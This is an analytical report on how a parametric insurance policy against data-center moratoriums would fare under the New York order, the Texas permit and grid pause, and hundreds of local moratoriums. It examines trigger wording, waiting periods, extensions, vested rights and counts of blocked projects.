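Under its text, the order is "not a blanket prohibition on new data center construction," as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients. News reports made it sound like a ban on building. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story, began by stating that no large data centers could be built in New York for up to a year. A developer without permits may see little practical difference between the order and a ban.

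For a policyholder, that difference could be worth $20 million. An insurer could read "halting or suspending" in Reinsurance News' description of the policy to mean only an order to stop work on a site. Under that reading, hardly any New York project would qualify for a payout, because Hochul's order doesn't require any builder to stop work.

A broader reading would cover any government act that prevents construction, including one that affects only permits. That would make the policy far more useful in New York, but it would pay mostly early-stage developers, some of whom would receive far more than they had lost. A fully permitted developer with a large loan and crews on site would not need a payout or receive one. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives the value of the affected projects, but the developers had probably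 spent only a small part of that sum.

The two readings matter most for a project that has only some of its permits. A developer might have closed its loan and started pouring foundations while still waiting for a state permit to draw cooling water. After July 14, the department would stop processing the application. The crews would finish the work they were allowed to do and leave, while interest on the loan kept accumulating. The developer would say that the order suspended construction, but the insurer could reply that it suspended a permit and that the developer took a risk by starting without it. Owners of such projects would need the payout most, though these projects should be rare because lenders usually want the main permits in place before they lend.

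If the policy's wording is ambiguous, the developer may have the advantage in court. *Data Center Legal Risks* (Chen, Viswanathan and Feltman-Frank, 2026) describes an Ohio case over a damaged data center in which the court relied partly on the principle that ambiguous insurance wording should be read in favor of coverage. Some courts apply that principle less readily when a large company has negotiated the wording with its own lawyers. A developer that has to sue also loses the quick payout that makes parametric insurance attractive.

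Arbol could avoid most of this by naming permits in the policy, as it may already do. The contract could list each state and local permit the project still needs and pay if a moratorium stopped officials from processing any of them for 90 days. The insurer could set a small payout for projects at the permit stage and a larger one for those under construction. Developers should also ask for a clause on incomplete applications, since in New York the outcome can depend on how quickly an official finished checking an application.

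### Maine's vetoed bill

Before New York's halt, a bipartisan majority of Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to King in *Hochul puts hold on large data centers in New York*. The moratorium did not take effect, so Arbol's policy would have paid nothing under either reading.

A threatened moratorium can still cost a developer money. While the Maine bill was pending, a cautious lender could have postponed a loan, or a tenant could have signed a lease in another state. A developer that lost its tenant this way would have the same loss whether the governor signed or vetoed the bill, but a veto would not trigger an insurance payout. The developer of a 30-megawatt project in New York has been in a similar position since June 4, not knowing whether a bill will stop its permits.

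Insurance could still help during such a wait. A lender that knew it would receive $20 million if the governor signed might close the loan before she decided. The developer would have to buy the policy before the bill looked likely to pass. In Maine the policy would not have paid out, but it might have kept a project on schedule.

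## Texas's pause on data center permits

On August 3, 2026, about three weeks after New York's order, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the operator of the state's main grid to stop approving connections for new data centers until officials had audited the projects. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. New York tied its halt to a review that should take about a year, but Abbott gave no end date. By early December, officials had lifted the pause on permits but apparently not the one on grid connections. Arbol's policy pays after a certain number of days, and in Texas a developer and an insurer could disagree about when to start and stop counting.

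### The August directive

Abbott wrote to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates utilities, and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. He required them to audit every data center seeking a connection "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward," according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 connection requests totaling over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centers made about 90% of the new power requests.

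Each developer had to provide five kinds of information, which the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists:

- Tax breaks and other public money the project receives or expects.
- How much electricity it will use, and how much it will generate itself.
- How much water it will use, where the water will come from and how the cooling system works.
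- What the developer will do about noise, lighting, traffic and other effects on neighbors.
- Who owns and controls the project.

Abbott said ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that failed to meet the requirements. But he set no limits on water use or noise, so developers could not tell from the directive what levels would be acceptable.

The pause did not affect data centers already operating. The Texas Tribune reported on the day of the announcement that it also did not cover campuses that are building their own power plants and do not need a grid connection, or parts of the state that ERCOT does not serve. One of those areas is El Paso, where developers are building several large data centers.

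The pause first stopped Batch Zero, ERCOT's study of which large projects were ready to go ahead and what power lines they would need. ERCOT had promised to tell developers by August 7 how it had classified their projects, but it postponed those notices, according to Argus Media. Most developers waiting for the study had probably not started building, so the delay would have cost them relatively little.

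### The legal force of a letter

Abbott acted by letter, without an executive order or a new law. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) concluded that the letter "effectively" imposed an immediate pause. The pause took effect because the agencies obeyed. Texas governors appoint the utility commissioners, who oversee ERCOT.

The agencies also had some legal authority. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and to cut their consumption in some circumstances. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes it as the legal foundation for the tighter oversight. But in July the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had asked the legislature for more power to regulate data centers. ERCOT also planned to ask the commission on August 20 for a "good cause exception" for the missed deadline, so it apparently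 did not think the governor's letter alone excused the delay.

That might have given a developer grounds to sue, but The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story covering the pause from August to November, mentions no such lawsuit. Developers had good reason not to sue the people who would decide on their connections. According to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026), the Data Center Coalition said the audit could "showcase the good actors", and within a week several operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to Abbott's standards.

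Some critics wanted a stricter pause. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle". Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against Abbott, said the pause "could be for one day".

### From grid connections to environmental permits

On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT had completed its review. TCEQ's permits cover air pollution and stormwater runoff from construction sites. Lopez (2026) reported in *Abbott directs TCEQ to pause data center permits* that Abbott's reason was that state agencies needed more information to make informed decisions.

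The agency did not stop completely. In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency at first said it was complying with the order (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It then said it had suspended the permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would have to review paper applications.

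In mid-August officials expected to audit 250 to 300 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), but ERCOT eventually sent its survey on community effects to 465. By November 5, 93% had responded. Only 28 of the 377 companies that the utility commission surveyed about water and power earlier in the year had answered. The threat of losing a grid connection probably explains much of the difference.

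Abbott lost the election to Hinojosa on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that grid officials had finished gathering information on community effects, and the agency resumed its usual permit reviews. ERCOT had not yet published its findings. It plans to report them to the utility commission on December 10, and the commission will discuss them on December 17. The notice did not cover grid connections, and that part of the pause appears to still be in effect.

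### Why Texas changed course

In the spring of 2026, Texas looked like one of the safest states for building a data center. It had at least 335 in operation, second only to Virginia, and gave them a sales tax exemption that the state comptroller valued at $3.2 billion. When a Texas county adopted a moratorium in May, Insurance Journal called it "a rare rebuke in growth-friendly Texas".

Abbott had courted the data center industry, but in June he asked legislators to end its tax exemptions, make data centers pay for their own grid connections and require them to recycle cooling water. The Real Deal (2026), a property magazine, called the reversal a "stunning heel turn". Abbott was running for reelection, and both Republicans and Democrats were fighting projects in their towns over power, pollution and water. By September some Texans thought the issue could decide the race (Medeiros, 2026).

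Requests to connect to the grid had grown far beyond what it could supply, so the election can't fully explain the pause. But the requests had been accumulating for some time, and the election helps explain why Abbott acted in August.

Arbol bases its premiums partly on a jurisdiction's past record, which would have been misleading in Texas. The state's low taxes and light regulation attracted hundreds of projects, which then provoked the opposition. Arbol also considers water supply and grid capacity, which would have given some warning in a state with droughts and requests for 474 gigawatts of power.

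More recent events would have been a better guide than the record. Abbott changed his position in June, nearly eight weeks before the pause, and the date of the election was public. An insurer could have used both facts to raise its prices in July, but that would not have helped with policies it had sold in the spring. An insurer that sells cover lasting several years also takes on the risk of what governors who have not yet been elected will do.

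### Does an instruction to agencies count?

Suppose a Texas developer had bought a policy in the spring on the same invented terms as before, with a $20 million payout after 90 days. The developer would first have to show that Abbott's letter was a covered action.

An insurer could argue that a letter is only an instruction and that nothing stopped until the agencies acted on it. That argument would matter if the policy required an ordinance, a statute or a formal order, so a developer should ask for wording that covers any government instruction that agencies follow. The insurer would have only a weak argument that the notice postponing the study came from a nonprofit corporation, ERCOT, and not a government department, since the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT is a governmental unit with sovereign immunity.

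Arbol does not sell its policy in places with active moratoriums, and both parts of the Texas pause were in effect when the policy launched. If Arbol turned Texas developers away that week, it presumably regarded the pause as a moratorium. Any developers who received ordinary quotes would have reason to ask whether a similar pause would count under the policy.

Another problem is that the policy reportedly covers halts to construction, and a missing approval does not always cause one. A builder can pour concrete without grid approval, though few lenders would finance it, but may be unable to clear the land without a stormwater permit. A developer that had started work under one of the permits the agency later suspended might have had to stop. That would be the clearest halt to construction in the episode, but it would have lasted only a few weeks.

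### Counting the days

The table shows when a 90-day waiting period would end, depending on which halt the policy covers and when the count starts.

| Halt | Start of the count | 90th day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | August 3, Abbott's letter | November 1 | Pause still in effect |
| Grid connections | August 20, utility commission's meeting | November 18 | Pause apparently still in effect |
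| Environmental permits | September 21, Abbott's letter | December 20 | Pause lifted after 53 days |
| Environmental permits | Late October, when the agency stopped automated filing | Late January 2027 | Pause lifted within a month |

A policy that covered grid approvals would probably have paid by now. The pause on environmental permits did more to stop construction, but it was too short to trigger a payout, so a policy that covered only those permits would have paid nothing.

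With a longer waiting period, whether the developer is paid could depend on the starting date. A 120-day period that began on August 3 ended on December 1. If it began on August 20, it will end on December 18, the day after the utility commission is due to discuss the audit. In that case, the developer will not receive the $20 million if the commission lifts the pause at that meeting.

The end of the pause is just as uncertain. Abbott had said that environmental permits must wait until ERCOT "completes its review", but his office let them resume when ERCOT had only finished collecting information. If a policy defined the end of the halt as the completion of the audit, the developer could keep counting days after the agency had resumed work. Counting until officials start processing applications again would be safer, but the 35 permitting actions show that this can be unclear too. An insurer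 could argue that the pause on permits did not begin until late October.

### Projects released one at a time

ERCOT could also clear projects in stages as it checks them, for example one data center on day 70 and another on day 130. If the policy counts the days until the whole pause ends, both developers collect, although the first waited less than 90 days. If the policy treats the pause as over once ERCOT clears any project, neither collects, although the second waited more than four months.

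The policy could count the days for each project separately, but the payout would then depend partly on the developer's actions. A developer that answered ERCOT's survey late, or refused to install a better cooling system, might wait longer and collect $20 million as a result. The insurer would want to exclude delays the developer caused. Someone would have to investigate why each project was waiting, and a parametric policy is supposed to make such investigations unnecessary.

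Exemptions could also make it unclear whether a developer can claim. The operators that committed to Abbott's standards may not have received anything in return, but a state could easily offer early approval to developers that bring their own power or recycle their water. If meeting such a condition might cost $50 million and a developer declined, the insurer could argue that the expense, rather than a moratorium, was holding up the project. The policy would have to state how much a developer must spend to escape a halt before it can claim.

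A project that fails the audit is in a worse position. ERCOT would refuse to connect it, and from then on the obstacle would be the refusal of that one project, which the policy does not appear to cover. If the refusal came before day 90, the developer could lose the whole project and receive no payout.

### The next governor

Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and has promised to keep data center approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. The regular session opens that month and can last 140 days. A pause that ran from her inauguration to the end of the session would last more than four months, longer than a 90-day waiting period.

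If the utility commission lifts Abbott's pause on December 17 and Hinojosa imposes another a month later, an insurer will probably treat them as separate events. A developer that had waited 136 days under Abbott's pause would then have to start the count again. If its policy expired at the end of December, it would also have to buy a new one. By then Hinojosa would have announced her plans, and coverage might be very expensive or unavailable.

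## County and town moratoriums

Two states have halted data centers, but counties, cities and townships have adopted hundreds of moratoriums. Most of the moratoriums that could trigger Arbol's policy are therefore local, and there are enough of them to check how many would last longer than a given waiting period.

### How many there are and where

The most detailed survey is *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026), a working paper that covers moratoriums on data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage up to April 29, 2026. Bommarito, a legal researcher, collected about 4,400 documents and used a language model to find the 709 that concerned moratoriums and to extract their terms. Bommarito then checked the records by hand and added cases from news reports. The resulting inventory has 222 entries in 30 states, about 207 of which cover data centers.

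The count of 222 moratoriums is approximate. The paper's abstract describes them all as enacted, but 19 entries list "proposed" instead of a length, and another has a note that it is not a moratorium. The survey also probably misses small townships that don't publish their records online.

Ohio has 35 entries, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24, which together make up 42% of the inventory. Governments adopted 59 of the moratoriums in 2025 and another 130 in the first four months of 2026.

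*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports more than 300 local bans and moratoriums from 2023 to the end of June. By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed one or the other, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). These totals include permanent bans, and probably moratoriums that have ended. In *fear of ai bubble could pop the bubble*, the investor's newsletter Interconnected counted only active moratoriums and found 55 in April and 183 in August.

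Most of these moratoriums stop very little construction. They are mainly in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new data centers are going elsewhere, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in moratorium areas, leaving out Texas's pause on environmental permits. It expected delays to only three projects, totaling 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other projects were outside the exact area covered, didn't need the suspended permits, or wouldn't need them until later.

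Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments increasingly act on data centers before a developer proposes one. According to Greenwood (2026) in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10 although it had no applications for one. A moratorium that stops no project is unlikely to lead to a claim, but it adds to the places where Arbol won't sell new policies.

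### How long they last

The median moratorium in Bommarito's survey lasts 365 days, and the middle half last between 182 and 365 days. The inventory gives a length in days, months or years for 137 of the data center entries. The table compares those initial lengths with three possible waiting periods, counting six months as 180 days.

| Waiting period | Moratoriums at least this long | Moratoriums longer than this |
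|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 131 (96%) | 118 (86%) |
| 180 days | 111 (81%) | 71 (52%) |
| 365 days | 68 (50%) | 8 (6%) |

The two columns differ so much because governments choose round numbers. Sixty of the 137 moratoriums last exactly a year and 40 last six months. Arbol's policy reportedly pays when a halt lasts longer than the waiting period. If the contract requires a halt of more than 365 days, almost no local moratorium would trigger it without an extension, but if it requires at least 365 days, half would. A developer would therefore do better with a waiting period a week or two shorter than one of these common lengths.

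The table counts the moratoriums that would last long enough for a payout, but a policy that also required a halt to construction on the insured site would pay far less often, because SemiAnalysis expects the moratoriums to delay few projects. Governments can also end a moratorium early. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because its new zoning rules were ready. About one in seven of the moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed has a clause ending the moratorium as soon as permanent rules take effect.

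About a quarter of the 137 are marked "pending," so some may never have taken effect. The label isn't reliable, though, because it also appears beside the moratorium in Madison, Wisconsin, which the city council had passed unanimously in January.

Some states limit how long a moratorium can last. In Texas, a city's moratorium on commercial development can last 90 days at first and 180 in total, so a policy that required a moratorium of more than 180 days would never pay out on one. California allows 45 days at first, with a four-fifths vote, and a city can extend that to two years. No Michigan appeals court has upheld a moratorium longer than six months, but the inventory lists about ten there that run for a year or more.

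A single vote can decide whether a policy pays. In Memphis, a proposed 18-month moratorium failed in a 6–6 tie, and on October 20, the day Arbol launched its policy, the council passed a 135-day version 7–5. The 18-month moratorium would have outlasted all three waiting periods in the table, but the 135-day one will outlast only the first unless the council extends it.

Campaigners favor longer moratoriums, and the AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* advises local governments to choose at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. A longer moratorium is also more likely to trigger a payout for any developer that is already insured.

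### DeKalb County's moratorium

One of Bommarito's most detailed cases is DeKalb County, Georgia, part of metropolitan Atlanta. A developer proposed a million-square-foot campus on about 95 acres in Ellenwood. Residents objected to its diesel generators, noise and water demand, and feared that their electric rates would rise.

In July 2025, the county's Board of Commissioners adopted a 100-day moratorium, due to expire on October 16. Georgia has no law that specifically authorizes moratoriums, and the county relied on its police power, a government's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. It acted by resolution, which is quicker than passing an ordinance. Georgia's Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that a "truly temporary" moratorium did not have to follow the state's usual zoning procedures.

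Under the resolution, the county could not accept applications for data centers or grant or deny permits for them. Data centers already operating could continue. As in New York, officials had halted permits rather than construction, so an insurer could have disputed a claim on those grounds.

The commissioners extended the moratorium in October and again in December, until June 2026. They used the time to develop five categories of data center, with different standards for different locations. According to Bommarito's account, this work was still under way in April 2026, but the inventory already lists the moratorium as replaced.

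If the Ellenwood developer had held a policy that covered halted permits and treated the extensions as part of one moratorium, a 90-day waiting period would have ended on about October 6, 2025, ten days before the original moratorium was due to expire. A 180-day period would have ended in early January 2026. A 365-day period would have ended on about July 8, 2026, so the policy would have paid nothing for a moratorium that ended in June, after more than 11 months.

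Nearby Coweta County ended its moratorium sooner. It adopted a 180-day moratorium in May 2025 while considering Project Sail, a campus that would reportedly cost $17 billion, and replaced the moratorium with a permanent ordinance in December. Bommarito writes that the county did this within the original 180 days, but a 180-day period starting in May would have ended by late November. Under a policy with a 180-day waiting period, the developer's payout would have depended on the exact dates the moratorium took effect and ended.

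### Do extensions count as one moratorium?

Bommarito found 17 extensions among 98 moratoriums, or about 17%. The eventual share will probably be higher, because most moratoriums were only a few months old and had not yet come up for renewal. Among the data center entries, the inventory lists 16 as extended, 25 as replaced by permanent rules and 12 as expired.

Extensions matter most to a developer whose local moratorium is initially short. Six of the 137 moratoriums had initial terms of less than 90 days, and officials extended four of them. A policy with a 90-day waiting period could pay on these four only if it counted the original term and the extension together.

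Adding the periods together doesn't always help the developer. In DeKalb, the first period lasted 100 days and the last about six months, so a policy with a 90-day waiting period could have paid twice if it treated each vote as a new moratorium and allowed more than one claim. With a 180-day waiting period, the developer would want the periods added together, because the first two were each shorter than 180 days and the third may have been too.

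The documents don't settle whether a later vote continues a moratorium or starts a new one. DeKalb's original resolution allowed the county to shorten or extend the moratorium, which suggests that the later votes continued it. In Kentucky, the city of La Grange and Oldham County passed new ordinances with their own findings, so an insurer could more plausibly call those separate acts. Bommarito's inventory generally treats an extension as part of the original moratorium, but a court may require new reasons for the extension.

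Two moratoriums are more likely to be treated as separate if there is a gap between them. Oliver County, North Dakota, adopted a 90-day moratorium in May 2025 and a 180-day moratorium in March 2026, about seven months after the first should have expired.

A policy could avoid much of this argument by counting the consecutive days on which officials refuse to process a class of permits, regardless of how many votes they take to keep the refusal in place. In Edmond, Oklahoma, the council voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027. Under such a policy, the count would continue through the extension.

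### Vested rights

A developer may be able to avoid a moratorium by showing that it has vested rights to continue under the old rules. Depending on the state, these rights may begin when the developer files a complete application or when it receives a permit. Spending money in reliance on a permit can strengthen its claim.

A moratorium often doesn't specify whether it covers projects that were already approved or had applications pending. Of 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, only 23% included any exemption. About 9% exempted approved projects, and 5% exempted applications filed before the moratorium began. State law may protect such projects anyway, but the developer might have to sue to prove it.

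ECO TIP West, which plans a 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, says it spent more than $11 million after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the land could be used for one. The county then adopted a moratorium that lasts until February 11, 2027, or until new zoning rules are approved. The company has sued to invalidate the moratorium, arguing that its rights had already vested, according to WilmerHale.

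A developer that challenged a moratorium in court while claiming on its insurance would be telling the court that the moratorium could not lawfully stop its project and telling the insurer that it had. If the developer won in court after the waiting period ended, the insurer could argue that the halt was never valid. Payment should therefore depend on whether officials refused to process the project, and the policy should specify whether the developer must return the money if it later wins.

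The same problem arises when a government had no power to adopt a moratorium. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have ruled that local governments there lack that power, yet Bommarito's inventory has an entry from each state. Officials can enforce an unlawful moratorium for months before a judge strikes it down.

A lawsuit can also end a moratorium quickly. When Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million in federal court, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. The commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium two weeks after adopting it. A policy with a 90-day waiting period would have paid the developer nothing, but the developer could resume its project.

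### Why developers rarely win compensation

RCM Hill dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, a thousandth of what it had demanded. Developers rarely do much better, because US courts give governments wide freedom to pause construction while they write new rules.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if nobody seizes the land. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owes compensation for the time such a regulation was in effect, even if officials later repeal it. The ruling did not decide whether a moratorium is a taking.

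The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on temporary moratoriums in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped development around Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it prepared a land use plan. Landowners argued that they were automatically owed compensation because they had lost all use of their property during that time. The court disagreed, 6 to 3, and held that judges must consider the property's value over its whole life, including the years after the moratorium ends.

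Judges therefore weigh how much the rule reduces the property's value, how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of government action it is. Owners win only a small minority of claims decided under this test, called the *Penn Central* test after a 1978 case.

A temporary halt may reduce a site's value only slightly. Suppose a site would be worth $50 million if construction could start today, and buyers discount future income by 8% a year. A one-year delay would reduce its value to about $46 million, a loss of 7%. The developer may also have lost a tenant and paid tens of millions of dollars in interest, but those losses may count for little under a test that focuses on the property.

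A longer moratorium is legally riskier for the government. The court said in *Tahoe-Sierra* that judges might view one lasting more than a year with "special skepticism." Bommarito considers a moratorium of six to 18 months strongly defensible if officials use the time to write rules. Most of the local moratoriums in the inventory last no longer than 18 months, so a developer can't count on compensation from the government to cover its losses. Insurance has an advantage because the developer doesn't have to prove that the government did anything wrong.

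### Attempts to override local moratoriums

States can prohibit local governments from adopting moratoriums. As of April 2026, only West Virginia had done so for data centers. Its House Bill 2014, signed in April 2025, bars counties and cities from restricting data centers that the state has certified. The ban covers local zoning and noise rules, which the state did not replace with its own standards. This angered residents and local officials, and by late 2025 some legislators were planning a bill to restore local control.

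States have gone further in limiting local control over other industries. At least 20 have limited local control over where solar farms can go, and Illinois bans local moratoriums on commercial solar and wind in farming and industrial districts. At least five states have restricted local rules on cryptocurrency mining, which also uses warehouses full of computers. Local limits on solar and wind built up for more than a decade before states responded, so more states could still override data center moratoriums.

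State and local governments often disagree about data centers. In December 2024, Michigan extended its tax exemptions for large data centers through 2050. Within about a year and a half, at least 34 Michigan communities had adopted, proposed or considered moratoriums. A tax exemption gives local officials a reason to accept a project but doesn't require them to.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced bills that would halt data center construction nationwide until Congress passes AI safeguards. AI Now wants any federal moratorium law to let states and towns keep stricter rules.

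A state override could prevent a payout by ending a moratorium before the waiting period is over. Most developers would still be better off, since they could build. But a county could sue to keep its moratorium, and lenders could withhold loans until the case ends. Legal uncertainty would then be causing the delay, and the policy might not cover it.

### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters favored tighter limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them. In the other 13 of those 40, they presumably rejected proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

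Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Trapnell also lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three, perhaps because the two sources classify partial bans differently. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data center construction. All seven measures in Illinois went against data centers.

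A permanent ban passed by voters may leave an insured developer worse off than a moratorium would. Arbol's policy reportedly covers moratoriums, and an insurer could argue that a ban is a different kind of event because it has no end date. It could also argue that a ballot measure is an act of the voters, not the government. A developer could reduce this risk by asking for wording that covers permanent bans and ballot measures.

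The risk is greatest where a ban follows a short moratorium. Monterey Park, California, adopted a 45-day moratorium in January 2026 and later extended it. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a ballot measure to ban data centers permanently (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Groton, Connecticut, had already followed a one-year moratorium with a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. If a ban replaced a moratorium on day 85 of a 90-day waiting period, the developer could lose both its project and its payout.

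*California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported on October 22 that other California governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, without waiting for an election. Courts may strike down some of the moratoriums. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center is challenging one in Imperial County, arguing that local opposition is not the "current and immediate threat" that California law requires. Until a judge rules, the developer can't be sure whether the moratorium is valid or how long it will last.

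## Projects stopped or delayed without a moratorium

When Arbol launched its policy, Claims Journal illustrated the risk by citing at least 106 projects, worth about $198 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. Most of those projects probably would not have led to a payout, because the policy reportedly covers only moratoriums. Projects can also be stopped or delayed when councils reject them, neighbors sue, or developers give up before a vote.

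### Data Center Watch's count

The figure comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Data Center Watch says its staff monitor activist groups, officials and social media to help clients judge the political risks to large projects. It sells its detailed findings, so it has a commercial interest in developers taking those risks seriously. But it has also warned against blaming delays on opposition alone, because power supply, regulation and the market matter too.

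*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch's first survey, counts a project as blocked if officials deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A project is delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, the survey counts it as delayed.

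A project that the survey lists as "delayed" may already have been approved. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the planning commission put off a decision on a $3 billion campus in July 2024, and the county approved it that October. The survey still listed the full $3 billion as delayed the following March, partly because residents might fight the substation that the campus needed.

The dollar figures are mostly developers' announced investments, and they are not always comparable. The survey lists a data center in Santa Clara, California, at $79 million, the price the developer paid for the property. It gives no value for an Amazon project in Warrenton, Virginia, although Amazon paid $39 million for the land.

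The table shows how the count has changed.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | At least $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| January to June 2026 | At least 106 | About $198 billion |

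The second row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, and the 2025 project count comes from Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two values for 2025, $152 billion and $156 billion, without explaining the difference. The figures for the 2026 quarters come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and Purnell's *New Data Centers Worth $68 Billion Disrupted in US, Data Show* (2026).

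Opposition disrupted more than twice as many projects in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, but their total value was only about a quarter higher. The average value per project fell from roughly $3.3 billion to $1.9 billion. Opponents may have opposed smaller projects, or more developers may not have disclosed their costs.

The two quarterly counts for 2026 add up to 120 projects, but the half-year count is 106. Some projects may have been stopped or delayed in both quarters and counted only once for the half-year. If so, either those projects had no published value or the half-year total counts their value twice, because the quarterly dollar values add up to it exactly. Customers who buy the full reports can check this against the project list, which is not public.

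Part of the increase since 2025 may also come from wider monitoring. The first survey covered 28 states, and by 2026 the group was tracking opponents in 49. The number of opposition groups it knew of rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, but only to 843 by the end of June (Fortune, 2026).

The share of projects disrupted has not clearly risen. The 20 projects disrupted in the spring of 2025 were two-thirds of those the group was tracking, according to Fortune (2026). The 45 disrupted in the spring of 2026 equaled more than half of the large developments it had begun tracking that quarter, Purnell reports. These shares use different totals, so they are only roughly comparable.

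### What a cancelled project costs its developer

The $198 billion is what the data centers would have cost to build, and developers had spent only a small part of it. Opposition usually stops a project while the developer is still acquiring land or seeking zoning approval, according to Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators. In the cancellations it describes, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure.

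The developer suing Chatham County, North Carolina, says it has spent more than $11 million on its planned 750-megawatt campus. Carbon Direct, a climate consultancy whose clients include Microsoft, uses a rule of thumb of $12 million per megawatt for AI data centers, which would put the campus at $9 billion. The developer's reported spending is roughly 0.1% of that estimate.

The total also includes delayed projects at their full value. In Santa Clara, the planning commission refused a permit in March 2024 and the city council granted it in August, a delay of about five months. If the developer had borrowed the full $79 million at 7% a year, the extra interest would have been about $2.3 million. The developer would have had other costs, but probably far less than $79 million.

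If all 106 developers had held the hypothetical $20 million policy from the earlier examples, and every one had collected, insurers would have paid $2.1 billion, about 1% of the $198 billion total. That total is therefore a very poor measure of how much insurance developers need, even before removing the projects that no moratorium affected.

### Projects that developers withdrew

*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a Carbon Direct study, covers 46 AI data centers that community opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. The most common outcome was withdrawal before a formal vote, which accounted for 20 projects. The study leaves out projects that failed for other reasons, such as a lack of power, and Gutierrez doesn't present it as complete.

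One of the largest was Tract's $14 billion Project Range, near Buckeye, Arizona. The site was on county land outside the city limits, so the neighboring cities of Buckeye and Goodyear could not veto it. Their planners wrote to the county, objecting to the buildings' height and the conflict with the cities' own plans. Residents also organized against the project, and Tract withdrew all four of its applications in April 2024, before any public hearing.

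A policy against moratoriums would have paid Tract nothing, because no government had stopped its project. Tract also lost much less than the project's published value suggests. In August 2024 it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, and development there is going ahead, according to NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers*. Data Center Watch counts the second project separately, so the first still accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion that its survey lists as blocked.

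Google proposed a $1 billion data center on 468 acres in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, through a company called Deep Meadow Ventures. A local public radio station revealed on July 1, 2025, that Google was behind the project, and opposition grew quickly. Google withdrew on September 22, minutes before the City-County Council was due to vote. By then, 16 councilors had publicly opposed the project.

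Google's withdrawal would not have triggered the policy either. Google had good reason to withdraw, because it could reapply after three months instead of waiting a year after a refusal. If an insurer offered $20 million for a refusal, some developers in that position would let the council vote, collect the money and wait out the year. An insurer would have to account for that incentive before covering refusals.

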